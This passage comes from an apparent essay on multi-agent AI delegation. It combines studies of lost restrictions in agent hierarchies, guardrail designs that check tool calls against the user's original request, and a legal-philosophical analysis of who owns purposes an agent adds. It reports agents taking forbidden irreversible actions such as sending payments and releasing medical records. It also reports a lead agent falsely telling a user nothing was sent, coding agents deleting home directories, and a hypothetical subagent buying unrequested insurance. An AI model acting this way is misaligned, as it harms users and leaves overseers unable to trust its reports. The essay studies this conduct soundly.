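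Goal drift is hard to spot because each action looks reasonable by itself. Shen and colleagues therefore trained a separate model to watch the work, compare it with the overall goal and step in when necessary. Across seven sets of questions, this raised a single agent's results by 6.66 points, although the model stepped in less than once per task on average. An untrained model in the same role raised them by only 1.84 points, and it lowered the results of a team of five agents. So an agent that sees the whole goal can get others back on track, but seeing the goal isn't enough. These were search tasks, which mostly test whether agents waste effort and miss the answer, so the results don't show whether an agent absorbed in its own part will also break a rule.

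### Writing the instructions

In *MASDRIFT*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents break rules when nobody is trying to trick them. They wrote 600 ordinary office tasks in areas such as finance, healthcare and law. In each task, the user asks for some work and reserves about three actions, nearly all of them irreversible, for later approval. For example, one user wants the agents to check a queue of payments to suppliers and prepare a batch for approval. The agents have tools for checking and drafting the payments, but also one that sends the money.

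Xu and colleagues gave the same tasks to single agents, to networks of two to eight peers who could hand work to each other, and to teams in which one to three levels of supervisors directed the workers. These are the averages for five models, each of which filled every position in its own teams:

| Arrangement | Runs with a forbidden action | Runs with all required work done | Tool calls per run |
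|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0.4% | 85.1% | 6 |
| Peers | 0.7% | 86.1% | 10 |
| One level of supervisors | 2.7% | 93.9% | 15 |
| Two levels | 11.7% | 98.1% | 33 |
| Three levels | 19.8% | 98.6% | 69 |

The average for all the supervised teams, including a version with specialised roles, was also 11.7 per cent. Supervised teams got more of the work done but took forbidden actions far more often. The number of agents doesn't explain this, because the team of eight peers had as many workers as the largest supervised team and took forbidden actions in less than 1 per cent of runs.

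Xu and colleagues warn against blaming the rise in forbidden calls on the extra levels alone, because deeper teams also hand over work more often and make more tool calls. Their counts allow a rough check. With GPT-5.4 Nano, a small model, forbidden calls made up about 0.7 per cent of all tool calls with one level of supervisors and almost the same share with three, so the increase in total calls accounts for nearly all of the rise. With Qwen3.7 Plus, the share rose from 0.4 to 2.2 per cent, so something else must have changed too. The comparison is also limited because each team attempted each task only once.

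The prompts differed as well. The single agent's prompt made it responsible for "staying within what the user asked for". Workers under a supervisor had instructions to complete their part "end-to-end" before reporting back. This wording may explain some of the gap between 0.4 and 11.7 per cent. But the supervisors' instructions required every message to have a heading for the limits the user had set, which should have made the restriction harder to forget.

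Another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, read the messages and judged whether the restriction was weaker or missing by the time it reached an agent that acted. It placed 88 per cent of the losses at the first handoff, and 72 per cent even with three levels of supervisors. Extra levels therefore seem to increase the number of workers relying on a message that has already left out the restriction, rather than weaken the restriction gradually.

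GPT-5.6 Sol lost the restriction most often, in 44.7 per cent of its team runs, yet its teams took a forbidden action in only 0.6 per cent. (The number of losses that Xu and colleagues list for Sol fits 200 tasks per arrangement, not 600.) Xu and colleagues then kept Sol as the lead and gave Nano every other role, as a company might do to save money. In the supervised arrangements, the rate of forbidden actions rose from 1.0 to 24.9 per cent. All-Nano teams averaged about 9 per cent, so the mixed teams did worse than teams made up of either model alone.

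In one mixed run, a doctor wanted a draft of a cardiology note to sign before it went back to the referring doctor. Sol wrote about 1,700 characters of instructions. It told the team to mark the note for signature, but never told them not to send it. The supervisor below Sol then passed on an empty message. Three workers each sent the note to the referring doctor, released it to the patient and filed it in an outside records system.

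Lost restrictions can't explain all the forbidden actions, though. With three levels of supervisors, Gemini 3.1 Pro took forbidden actions in 23 per cent of runs, but the judge found the restriction lost in only 1 per cent. Qwen's gap looks even wider, although the counts of its lost restrictions are inconsistent. In a sample that people had also labelled, the judge agreed with them 91 per cent of the time and missed about one loss in six. That error rate is too low for the judge to have missed losses in another fifth of Gemini's runs. In most of the runs with forbidden actions, Gemini's workers seem to have received the restriction and acted against it anyway.

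### Ready to finish

OpenAI reports that when its models misbehave in coding work, it is mostly because they are overeager to complete the task and assume that anything the user hasn't clearly prohibited is allowed. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond what users intended more often than its predecessor, though still rarely, and did so more often when its instructions stressed persistence. This eagerness seems to come partly from training and partly from prompts, but OpenAI doesn't trace it to any particular part of the training.

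A model with this habit assumes that anything not forbidden is allowed, so a lost restriction can be very dangerous. A human assistant who hears only "book the Linden" might still hesitate before using someone else's credit card. Oddly, Sol was the most restrained of the five models in the office tasks. Xu and colleagues didn't test coding, so Sol may behave differently there.

Sol became notorious for deleting files. OpenAI released it on 9 July 2026 with an "ultra" mode. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), Sol can delegate work to other models in this mode. The next day the investor Matt Shumer, who was using ultra mode in OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, reported that Sol had deleted most of the files in his Mac's home directory while cleaning up. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, a subagent reviewing the work reportedly misread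 "$HOME" and ran a command to delete the whole directory, which Shumer stopped too late to save most of his files.

Xu and colleagues present this as a case of authority getting lost in delegation. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, gave a different explanation, saying that such deletions most commonly happened when users gave the model full access and turned off the protections (quoted in Willison, 2026). He said the model would try to set $HOME to a temporary directory and then, by "an honest mistake", delete the real home directory.

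$HOME stands for whichever directory the computer currently assigns to it, much as "I" stands for whoever is speaking. Deleting $HOME is harmless if it stands for a temporary directory, but it erases the user's files if it stands for the user's own directory. If OpenAI is right, the agent had a sensible aim and failed to carry it out, like Anscombe's shopper who comes home with the wrong thing. OpenAI's statement doesn't mention a subagent or a lost restriction, so Shumer's case is weak evidence that delegation caused the deletion.

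Another user's account fits delegation better. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* reports that, according to the developer Joey Kudish, Sol finished his task correctly and then began a clean-up he had never requested. He says a subagent received a wrong or incomplete path for the clean-up and started deleting his home directory. If he is right, Sol added a job of its own and then gave the subagent faulty instructions. Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* reports that Sottiaux said OpenAI didn't want the system to behave like this even with full access, and promised more safeguards.

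### Receiving the reports

When the subagents finish, the lead agent turns their reports into an answer for the user. It can leave out what went wrong or report a success that never happened.

Xu and colleagues describe a run in which a clinic's user wanted a child's immunisation record prepared for a nurse to check before anything went to the child's school. (The people and records are invented.) Sol was in charge and told the two supervisors under it not to send anything. One supervisor passed an empty message to its two workers. Each worker inferred the job from the information it had and sent the record to the school. One had written "transmit to school" into its plan. In the other half of the team, a worker that received the ban stopped at the draft and asked the user what to do.

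Sol reported at the end that nothing had been sent, which matched Sol's orders to the workers but not what they did. The user had no reason to check, so the false report was arguably worse for her than the lost restriction. The hotel user would be in the same position if the reply "not paid" were based on the lead agent's orders rather than on what happened.

### Why copying is easier than delegating

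DeepSeek V4 Flash kept nearly every fact when it only had to copy text in Zeng's experiment, but lost the restriction in 6.8 per cent of runs when it had to lead a team in MasDrift. The two tests used different texts and marked them differently, so the size of the gap doesn't mean much. Most other models in MasDrift lost the restriction in only 1 or 2 per cent of runs. The large losses came from Sol, which Zeng didn't test. A model that copies well can still lose a restriction when it delegates, because delegating is a different kind of task, but these results don't show that strong models in general do so.

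An agent that copies its instructions to the next agent has to keep all of them, including any bans and budgets. When a lead agent divides up a task instead, it has to choose which instructions each subagent needs. It can safely leave a ban on payment out of its note to a search subagent that has no way to pay. But if it considers only what a subagent is supposed to do, and forgets what else the subagent could do, it may leave out a ban that the subagent is able to break.

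Restrictions also fit badly into plans. A plan lists actions, so an agent that checks it for unfinished items will never come across a restriction such as "don't pay."

Sol's cardiology instructions suggest a further explanation. "Mark the note for signature" is what someone might write who knows that unsigned notes aren't sent out and expects everyone else to know it too. Experienced people make the same mistake with junior colleagues. A worker as capable as Sol might work out what the instruction meant, but Nano didn't. That would explain how all-Sol teams could lose the restriction so often and do so little harm. However, Xu and colleagues didn't test this, and Sol may just be cautious about sending things.

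### Going back to the user's request

Xu and colleagues compared two ways of protecting a restriction. Both begin with a separate model that reads the user's request and writes a rule for every tool. The rule states what the tool may be used on, and whether the agents may use it now, only after approval or never. Whenever an agent tries to use a tool, the system gives the attempt two scores. The first, ρ, is 0 if the attempt fits what the rule covers, 1 if that is unclear and 2 if it doesn't fit. The second, ζ, is 0 for "now", 1 for "after approval" and 2 for "never". The larger score decides:

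verdict = max(ρ, ζ), where 0 means allow, 1 means ask the user and 2 means refuse

If the booking subagent tries to pay for the room at the Linden, ρ is 0 but ζ is 1, so the system asks the user. If it tries to pay for a different hotel, ρ is 2 and the system refuses.

One design checks every attempt against the original rules, P₀. The other sends a copy of the rules along with each handoff. An agent may tighten its copy before passing it on but can never loosen it, so after k handoffs the rules are at least as strict as the originals:

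Pₖ ⊑ … ⊑ P₁ ⊑ P₀

When agents pass the rules along, none can give another more authority than it has. This design almost eliminated forbidden actions, but with some models it also blocked more than half of the tool calls that the work required, and the share of finished tasks fell by up to 36.3 percentage points. The agents tightened the rules too much because they couldn't foresee what those further down would need.

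Going back to the original rules worked better. Forbidden actions fell for every model, and in the mixed teams of Sol and Nano they fell from 12.5 to 2.0 per cent across all team arrangements. Finished work also fell, by 1.6 points on average. Most of the remaining forbidden actions happened because the test had no real user and approved every request for confirmation. When Xu and colleagues recalculated the results as if the user had always refused, at most 0.1 per cent of runs still contained a forbidden action.

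The agents in the middle lost the restriction when they passed it on as prose and made it too strict when they passed it on as rules. It was best preserved in the design that didn't make them responsible for it. This suggests that the user's original request is a more reliable record of her intention than the latest message about it. Searle and Dennett could both accept that. For Searle, only the user has an intention, and her own words are the closest thing to it that a machine can consult. For Dennett, an agent succeeds if its actions fit the best interpretation of her request, and this design compares those actions with the request directly.

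The system still has to interpret the request, because a model writes the rules. But it does this only once, and that model has no other task to finish. The design also suits some wishes better than others. The system can enforce "don't pay" by blocking a tool, but no rule about tools can determine whether a rating of 8 is quiet enough. And if the user changes her mind, the system needs to update the rules, or it will keep enforcing wishes she has withdrawn.

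### Whether a lost restriction is a new purpose

Suppose the lead agent forgets to pass on "don't pay until I say so". The booking subagent may now have a new purpose, or only a damaged version of the user's. One way to decide is to compare the outcomes that would satisfy each instruction. Let G be the set of outcomes in which a quiet hotel near the clinic is holding a room, and R the set in which nobody has paid without the user's approval. Any outcome in both sets, G ∩ R, satisfies her request.

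Without the restriction, any outcome in G will do, including everything she would have accepted and some things she has forbidden. The minimum rating of 8 instead rules out some hotels she would have liked. If the aim is to pay straight away, no outcome that achieves it can satisfy her request.

By this test, losing a restriction damages the old purpose but doesn't create a new one, which has to come from something else. The results for Sol support this, since its teams lost the restriction in almost half of their runs but hardly ever acted on the loss. In the clinic, the supervisor's empty message gave no purpose, and the worker supplied a new one when it wrote "transmit to school".

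A purpose can be damaged until it is useless to the person who had it and still be the same purpose. Someone could object that intentions can't be divided so neatly, since her whole point may have been to avoid committing to a date in case the surgeon moved the operation. If so, a paid, non-refundable room would be worse than no room, and the shortened instruction would keep nothing that she cared about, but this would still be damage to her purpose and not a change to a different one.

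Dennett's approach raises a harder problem. If an agent pays whenever nobody has told it not to, the best way to predict its behaviour may be to treat it as aiming to complete every booking, including payment. In that case, the handoff removed an obstacle to an aim the agent already had and brings to every user's task. But the user never wanted anyone to pay early, and probably nobody at the company that trained the agent did either.

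## Who owns a purpose that the chain added

Suppose the user approves payment for the €240 room at the Hotel Linden. The booking subagent pays for it and also buys cancellation insurance for €19. The user never mentioned insurance, the lead agent's note contained nothing about it, and the subagent knows nothing about the operation. But the purchase has an obvious purpose, which is to get the money back if the trip is cancelled.

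Someone can own a purpose by forming it, as the user formed the purpose of finding a quiet room. She can also own it by endorsing it, even if it started elsewhere, as a manager does when she takes up an assistant's suggestion. Or she can own it by having to answer for it, which may mean explaining it, apologising or paying. People who buy insurance for themselves usually own the purpose in all three ways, but in the hotel case different parties may own it in different ways.

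### Five possible owners

The user pays first, because the €19 for the insurance is charged to her card. Searle's remark that tools extend our purposes gives some support to treating the insurance as her purpose, but a tool can only extend a purpose that she has. If a carpenter's hammer slips and breaks a tile, she may have to replace it even though she didn't mean to break it.

Dennett's approach makes a better case that the user owns the purpose. Everything she has said and done may suggest that she would hate to lose money if the surgeon moved the date. In that case, the insurance serves something she already wanted. But the subagent had none of this evidence, so it would have served her purpose by luck, like the clinic's staff when they reserved a room as a courtesy.

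The developer that trained the model is another candidate, since Searle traces a computer's apparent intentionality partly to the people who program it. If the developer's staff trained the model to sell insurance policies for a commission, they formed the purpose. More probably, training rewarded bookings that didn't go wrong, and the model acquired a cautious habit that nobody had planned. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, training can give a model's states functions of this kind. That may explain where the habit came from, but a developer that trains a model to be cautious hasn't thereby decided to insure a particular booking.

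The agent's deployer may be a travel firm that licensed the model and wrote its standing instructions. If those instructions include "protect customers' bookings where you can", somebody at the firm formed a general purpose and the agent chose insurance as a means to it. A follower of Searle can accept this, because a person meant the instruction. If the instructions include nothing like that, the firm didn't form the purpose, but it may still be best placed to answer for it, because it chose the model, controls what the agent can buy, and can give refunds.

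Dennett could also say that the purpose is the agent's own. Suppose the subagent ticks the insurance box again when a page reload clears it, skips insurance when a room is already refundable, and compares prices when the site offers two policies. Treating it as trying to protect the booking would then predict much of its behaviour. If it instead ticks every box on the page, including the newsletter box, a simpler explanation is that it fills in forms. Haugeland would want to know more, such as whether the subagent cares that the policy really covers her.

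Even if the agent formed the purpose, it can't answer for it in the usual ways. It has no €19 to give back, and Butlin and Viebahn would add that losing people's trust isn't bad for it. In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle go further and deny that agency is a property a system has. They think people attribute agency to one another, in ways tied to holding someone to account, and they warn that calling a model an agent can shift blame away from the companies that make it. The warning is fair, but it doesn't show that the agent had no purpose, since a firm could admit that its agent came up with the insurance by itself and still owe the refund.

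The remaining answer is that nobody owned the purpose. A follower of Searle would mean that there was no purpose to own. The purchase only looked purposeful, as a dry lawn looks thirsty, and something in the software caused the €19 charge. A follower of Dennett would mean that no person formed or endorsed the purpose, though the system may have had the purpose of protecting the booking. He would expect the agent to pursue the same aim the next time it hires a car. A follower of Searle can make that prediction too, since he allows as-if talk, but he would describe the behavior as a regularity in a machine.

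### Messengers and representatives

Neither philosopher settles who has to pay for the insurance, but lawyers have long had to decide such questions. German law distinguishes a messenger, who delivers somebody else's declaration, from a representative (an agent in the legal sense, not an AI agent), who makes a declaration for somebody else. A boy who takes a hotel a note reading "one room, 14 May" is a messenger, while a secretary told to find and book a suitable room is a representative. The distinction is close to the one between a carrier and an interpreter.

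Suppose the boy delivers the order by word of mouth and says "15 May". Section 120 of the German Civil Code (in the English translation provided by the Federal Ministry of Justice) lets the sender undo a declaration that a messenger transmitted incorrectly, if she wouldn't have made it in that form. According to Ackermann (2013), the reasoning is that the error is like the sender's own slip of the pen. But section 122 makes her compensate the hotel for what it lost by relying on the booking, unless the hotel knew about the error or should have known.

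Section 120 covers both the people and the "facilities" that someone uses to send a declaration, so it applies whether or not the messenger has a mind, which would be compatible with Searle's view.

Under section 164, what a representative declares in the principal's name binds her directly, as long as he keeps within his authority. If the secretary chooses a hotel that his employer dislikes, she still has a booking there. Where a legal question depends on a mistake or on what somebody knew, the representative's state of mind generally counts instead of the principal's under section 166. If he types "15" when he means "14", she may be able to undo the booking because of his mistake. If he deliberately chose the 15th because he thought it would suit her, he made no such mistake, and she remains bound by the booking.

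Section 166 also prevents a principal from relying on a representative's ignorance of something the principal knew. Someone who knows that a car has bad brakes can't instruct a friend to buy it and then complain that the friend didn't know about them.

A representative who goes beyond his authority is in a worse position. Under section 177, the contract binds the principal only if she approves it. If she refuses, section 179 generally lets the other party demand that the representative perform the contract himself or pay damages. If he didn't know that he lacked authority, he owes only what the other party lost by relying on it.

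None of these rules fits the insurance well. A messenger's error requires an original message, and the user had sent none about insurance. If the subagent is a representative, much depends on the scope of its authority. Mondaq's *Contracting by Agent* distinguishes whether a user's delegation covers the particular item, price or bundle from whether the resulting transaction counts as assent to its terms. A room with insurance is a bundle, and the user had approved only the room. But if the subagent exceeded its authority, the insurer's claim under section 179 would be against a program with no money, and the insurer would bear the loss unless a person or company took the program's place.

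Treating the subagent as a representative could also hurt the user. Suppose the policy doesn't pay when a hospital moves an operation, and the subagent opened the page that states this exclusion. Dennett could say that the subagent knew about it. If section 166 applied, the law might then treat the user as if she had known too, although she never saw the page. On Searle's view the subagent knew nothing, so there would be no knowledge to attribute to her under section 166.

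American law raises a similar difficulty. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) quotes a standard definition that requires an agent to show that he agrees to act for the principal. Kolt nevertheless thinks agency law helps identify what can go wrong. If a user tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into a million on a retail platform, someone has to decide which implicit limits apply and when the agent should check with the user. Kolt is less hopeful about the usual remedies, such as incentives and monitoring, because AI agents work very fast and people often can't interpret their decisions.

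### What courts have done with automated systems

Courts have mostly avoided asking what a machine meant, as the German Federal Court of Justice did in *Flugticketbuchung unter Einsatz elektronischer Kommunikationsmittel* (2012, case X ZR 37/12). A man had booked flights from Dresden to Larnaca for himself and a companion. He typed "noch unbekannt" ("not yet known") in the boxes for the companion's name, although the form warned that names couldn't be changed later. The airline's system confirmed a seat for "Mr. Noch unbekannt" and charged €365.42 for the two of them. When the man phoned with a name, the airline refused to add it, so he flew alone and sued.

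The lower court had treated "noch unbekannt" as the passenger's name. The Federal Court disagreed, holding that the person or company using a computer system makes the declaration, and that its content depends on how a human recipient could fairly understand it. A human would have seen that the customer wanted to choose his companion later, which the airline had ruled out. The two sides had therefore never agreed about the second seat, even though their computers had exchanged matching words. The customer got back €182.71 for that seat but received no compensation for being refused a seat.

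Apparently nobody at the airline had read the booking, and the airline hadn't installed a check on names because of the cost. The court therefore relied on an imaginary reader, so an unread message can have a definite legal meaning without anyone opening a log afterwards. A human at the insurance company would presumably take the subagent's tick for an order by the customer. But the ruling concerned a form with fixed rules, and it doesn't settle whether the user or the travel firm is "using" an agent that decides what to buy.

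In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal looked for a human state of mind at an earlier stage. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it by computer program. After a fault in 2017, B2C2's program sold currency at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades and argued that the buyers' mistake made the contracts void. B2C2's knowledge mattered to that defence, but no one at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened.

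The majority held that the relevant knowledge was the programmer's. They asked whether he had written the program knowing that only someone acting under a mistake would ever accept such an offer, and intending to exploit that mistake. They found that he hadn't, and Quoine lost. They also counted anything he or the person running the program learned before the contract was made, so that nobody could discover a mistake and leave a program running to exploit it.

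The judges relied on the programs being deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. A programmer had chosen the rule behind each trade, but nobody wrote a rule about the €19, and a language model may buy insurance on one occasion and not on the next. Examining what the developer had in mind during training would probably reveal nothing about insurance. The judges' comments on later knowledge are more useful here. The first unwanted policy may surprise the travel firm, but if the firm keeps its commission and leaves the agent unchanged after five hundred complaints, it has arguably endorsed a purpose that nobody formed.

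In the American dispute over Perplexity's shopping agent, the appeal judges only had to decide who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. Stockopedia reports that one of them, John Hinderaker, asked at the hearing, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" The judges didn't need to answer that question to reach their ruling in August 2026. They described the assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*), which meant that the user was the one who had accessed Amazon's computers.

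JOLT Digest compares the trial court's approach to treating Perplexity as a friend whom the user sends to a shop, and who needs his own permission from the shop. The appeal judges instead treated the agent as an extension of the user. According to Cooley, they relied on how the assistant communicates. It sends screenshots to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions, but only the user's own computer communicates with Amazon. The result could change if Perplexity had more control over the agent or its servers contacted Amazon directly.

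MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the same court left the ruling in place in September. The narrow ruling concerns two anti-hacking laws at an early stage of the case, and the judges said they weren't deciding whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways for the assistant's actions. In comments on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks where the decision leaves users if the company isn't the one acting. Someone who counts as having accessed a booking site through her agent hasn't necessarily agreed to buy whatever the agent put in the basket.

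### When nobody seems to owe an answer

Suppose the lead agent had told the user, "I won't buy anything you haven't approved." Buying the insurance would have broken that promise. The travel firm can refund the €19, but it's less clear who broke the promise.

Guido Löhr's *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* is about this kind of case. Promises and assertions create obligations to particular people. If you tell a friend that the bank is open on Sunday and it isn't, you owe your friend, but no one else, an apology or an excuse. Löhr argues that naming a company as the chatbot's proxy, or the speaker behind it, doesn't always mean that someone has this obligation.

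Löhr imagines a future version of Amazon's Alexa that goes on learning after its owner takes it home. If the owner orders chocolate through it and gets socks, Amazon owes her the chocolate, and Löhr thinks the proxy account works well there. But suppose she tells Alexa to turn the oven on at six and comes home to cold food. Amazon's technicians find no defect, and Amazon had stated in the manual that learning would take time. Löhr concludes that neither Amazon nor the engineer, who couldn't control or predict the failure, is responsible for it. Alexa seems to owe her an apology but can't be responsible in the ordinary sense. Löhr says we must either deny that such machines speak, which would leave us without words for what they do, or broaden our idea of responsibility to include them, which he prefers.

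The example is rather favourable to Amazon. A company that sells an oven controller knowing it will spoil dinners for months has made a choice, and could owe something for each spoiled dinner. Ordinary use also doesn't retrain most language models, so the travel firm can't say that its agent is still learning the customer's preferences. And companies already answer for sentences that no employee wrote. A railway apologises when its departure board shows the wrong time, and passengers find the apology normal. Löhr could reply that a departure board doesn't hold conversations or make promises. That difference is real, but it may only mean that the firm should say in advance that it will honour its agent's promises.

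It would also help if people could be responsible for actions they didn't perform, and Blomberg (2023) argues in *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another’s Free Intentional Action* that they can. In the paper's example, Stringer wants Mouzone dead. He knows that Mouzone murdered Omar's beloved, and that if he tells Omar, there is an 80 per cent chance that Omar will decide to kill Mouzone and succeed. Stringer tells him, and Omar freely kills Mouzone. In a second version, Stringer shoots Mouzone himself, again with an 80 per cent chance of success.

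Blomberg thinks Stringer is equally to blame in both versions. Each time he directly controls only a small action, moving his lips or his finger, and the death follows in the way he intended and foresaw. Omar is fully to blame too, but that doesn't reduce Stringer's blame. Stringer can be to blame without having authorised Omar to act for him, and Blomberg doesn't insist that Stringer "killed" anyone, since who did it and who is responsible are separate questions. The law is more lenient, at least in England and America, where Omar's free choice would normally break the link between Stringer and the death.

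If Blomberg is right, a firm can't defend itself by saying that its agent has a mind of its own. Suppose the firm wants commissions and knows that telling the agent to "protect the booking" usually leads it to buy insurance. The firm is responsible whether the agent is like the gun, as it is for Searle, or a little more like Omar, as it may be for Dennett.

But Blomberg's argument depends on Stringer having intended the killing. Blomberg mentions that people who recklessly or negligently bring about another's wrongdoing can be responsible to a lesser degree, which would cover the firm that ignored five hundred complaints. It may not cover the first policy, the sort of case Löhr has in mind, because nobody intended that policy or had reason to expect it.

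Garcia-Godinez (2026), in *Proxy Responsibility*, separates blame from the duty to compensate for a loss. This distinction helps here because a refund can be due even if nobody has done wrong. When a proxy stays within the power that the principal gave him, the principal is the author of the action and has to compensate anyone it harms. If the proxy exceeds that power, he is the author and has to compensate the principal, though the principal may also be liable for poor supervision.

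The insurance went beyond what the user approved, so on this account it belongs to the subagent, if the subagent can be a proxy. Garcia-Godinez requires a proxy to be an autonomous agent with intentions, so a dog can't be one. If a dog bites the postman, its owner has to pay, but she isn't the author of the bite. Garcia-Godinez calls this ownership without authorship. For a follower of Searle, it is probably the best model for the €19.

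Someone still has to decide who counts as the dog's owner. The user sent the agent on the errand, but the firm supplied it, set its limits and can change its behaviour, so the firm looks more like the owner. Garcia-Godinez gives an example that supports this, in which an IT company installs an AI system for a client and has to compensate for the damage when the system later breaks data protection rules. He treats the company as the proxy and the AI system as something the company supplied.

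### Approving the insurance afterwards

The next morning the lead agent writes, "Your room at the Linden is booked and insured against cancellation. The total was €259." The user replies, "Good idea, thanks." She has now endorsed the insurance, so it would be odd for her to ask for the €19 back.

German law goes further and backdates her approval. Under section 184 of the Civil Code, a contract that somebody made without authority normally counts, once approved, as valid from the time he made it. The rule makes sense for contracts because it prevents a gap in the cover, but it can't give the user a purpose that she didn't have the night before.

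Under the Code, her silence doesn't count as approval. The insurer can ask her whether she approves, and if she doesn't answer within two weeks, section 177 counts that as a refusal. An app that keeps the insurance unless the customer objects treats silence as approval instead.

Suppose the lead agent writes only, "Your room at the Linden is booked. The total was €259." The user says thanks to that as well. Garcia-Godinez, following Donald Davidson, points out that people intend an action only under some descriptions. A company may authorise a spokesperson to announce a new policy without becoming the author of the insulting words she uses. The same seems true of approval afterwards. The user approved a payment of €259 for a room, but she didn't approve buying insurance with part of it. She could have noticed that the total was €19 higher than before. Missing this might count against her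 in an argument about the refund, but it doesn't mean she endorsed the added purpose.

A summary can be enough, though. People endorse purposes without knowing every detail of how others carry them out, and she can understand what the €19 was for from "insured against cancellation" without reading forty messages between agents. If the policy turns out not to pay when a hospital moves an operation, she can say that she agreed with the aim but the agent bought the wrong thing.

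The user asked to approve payments, and she can only use that right if someone tells her what she is paying for. This weakens the argument that she accepted the risk by choosing a service that reports in summaries. The Singapore judges made a similar argument about the traders, who could have bargained for a right to review each contract and hadn't.

The summary therefore has to mention whatever the agents added, and an agent has to decide what counts as an addition. An agent that regards insurance as an ordinary part of booking a room may buy it and, for the same reason, leave it out of the summary.
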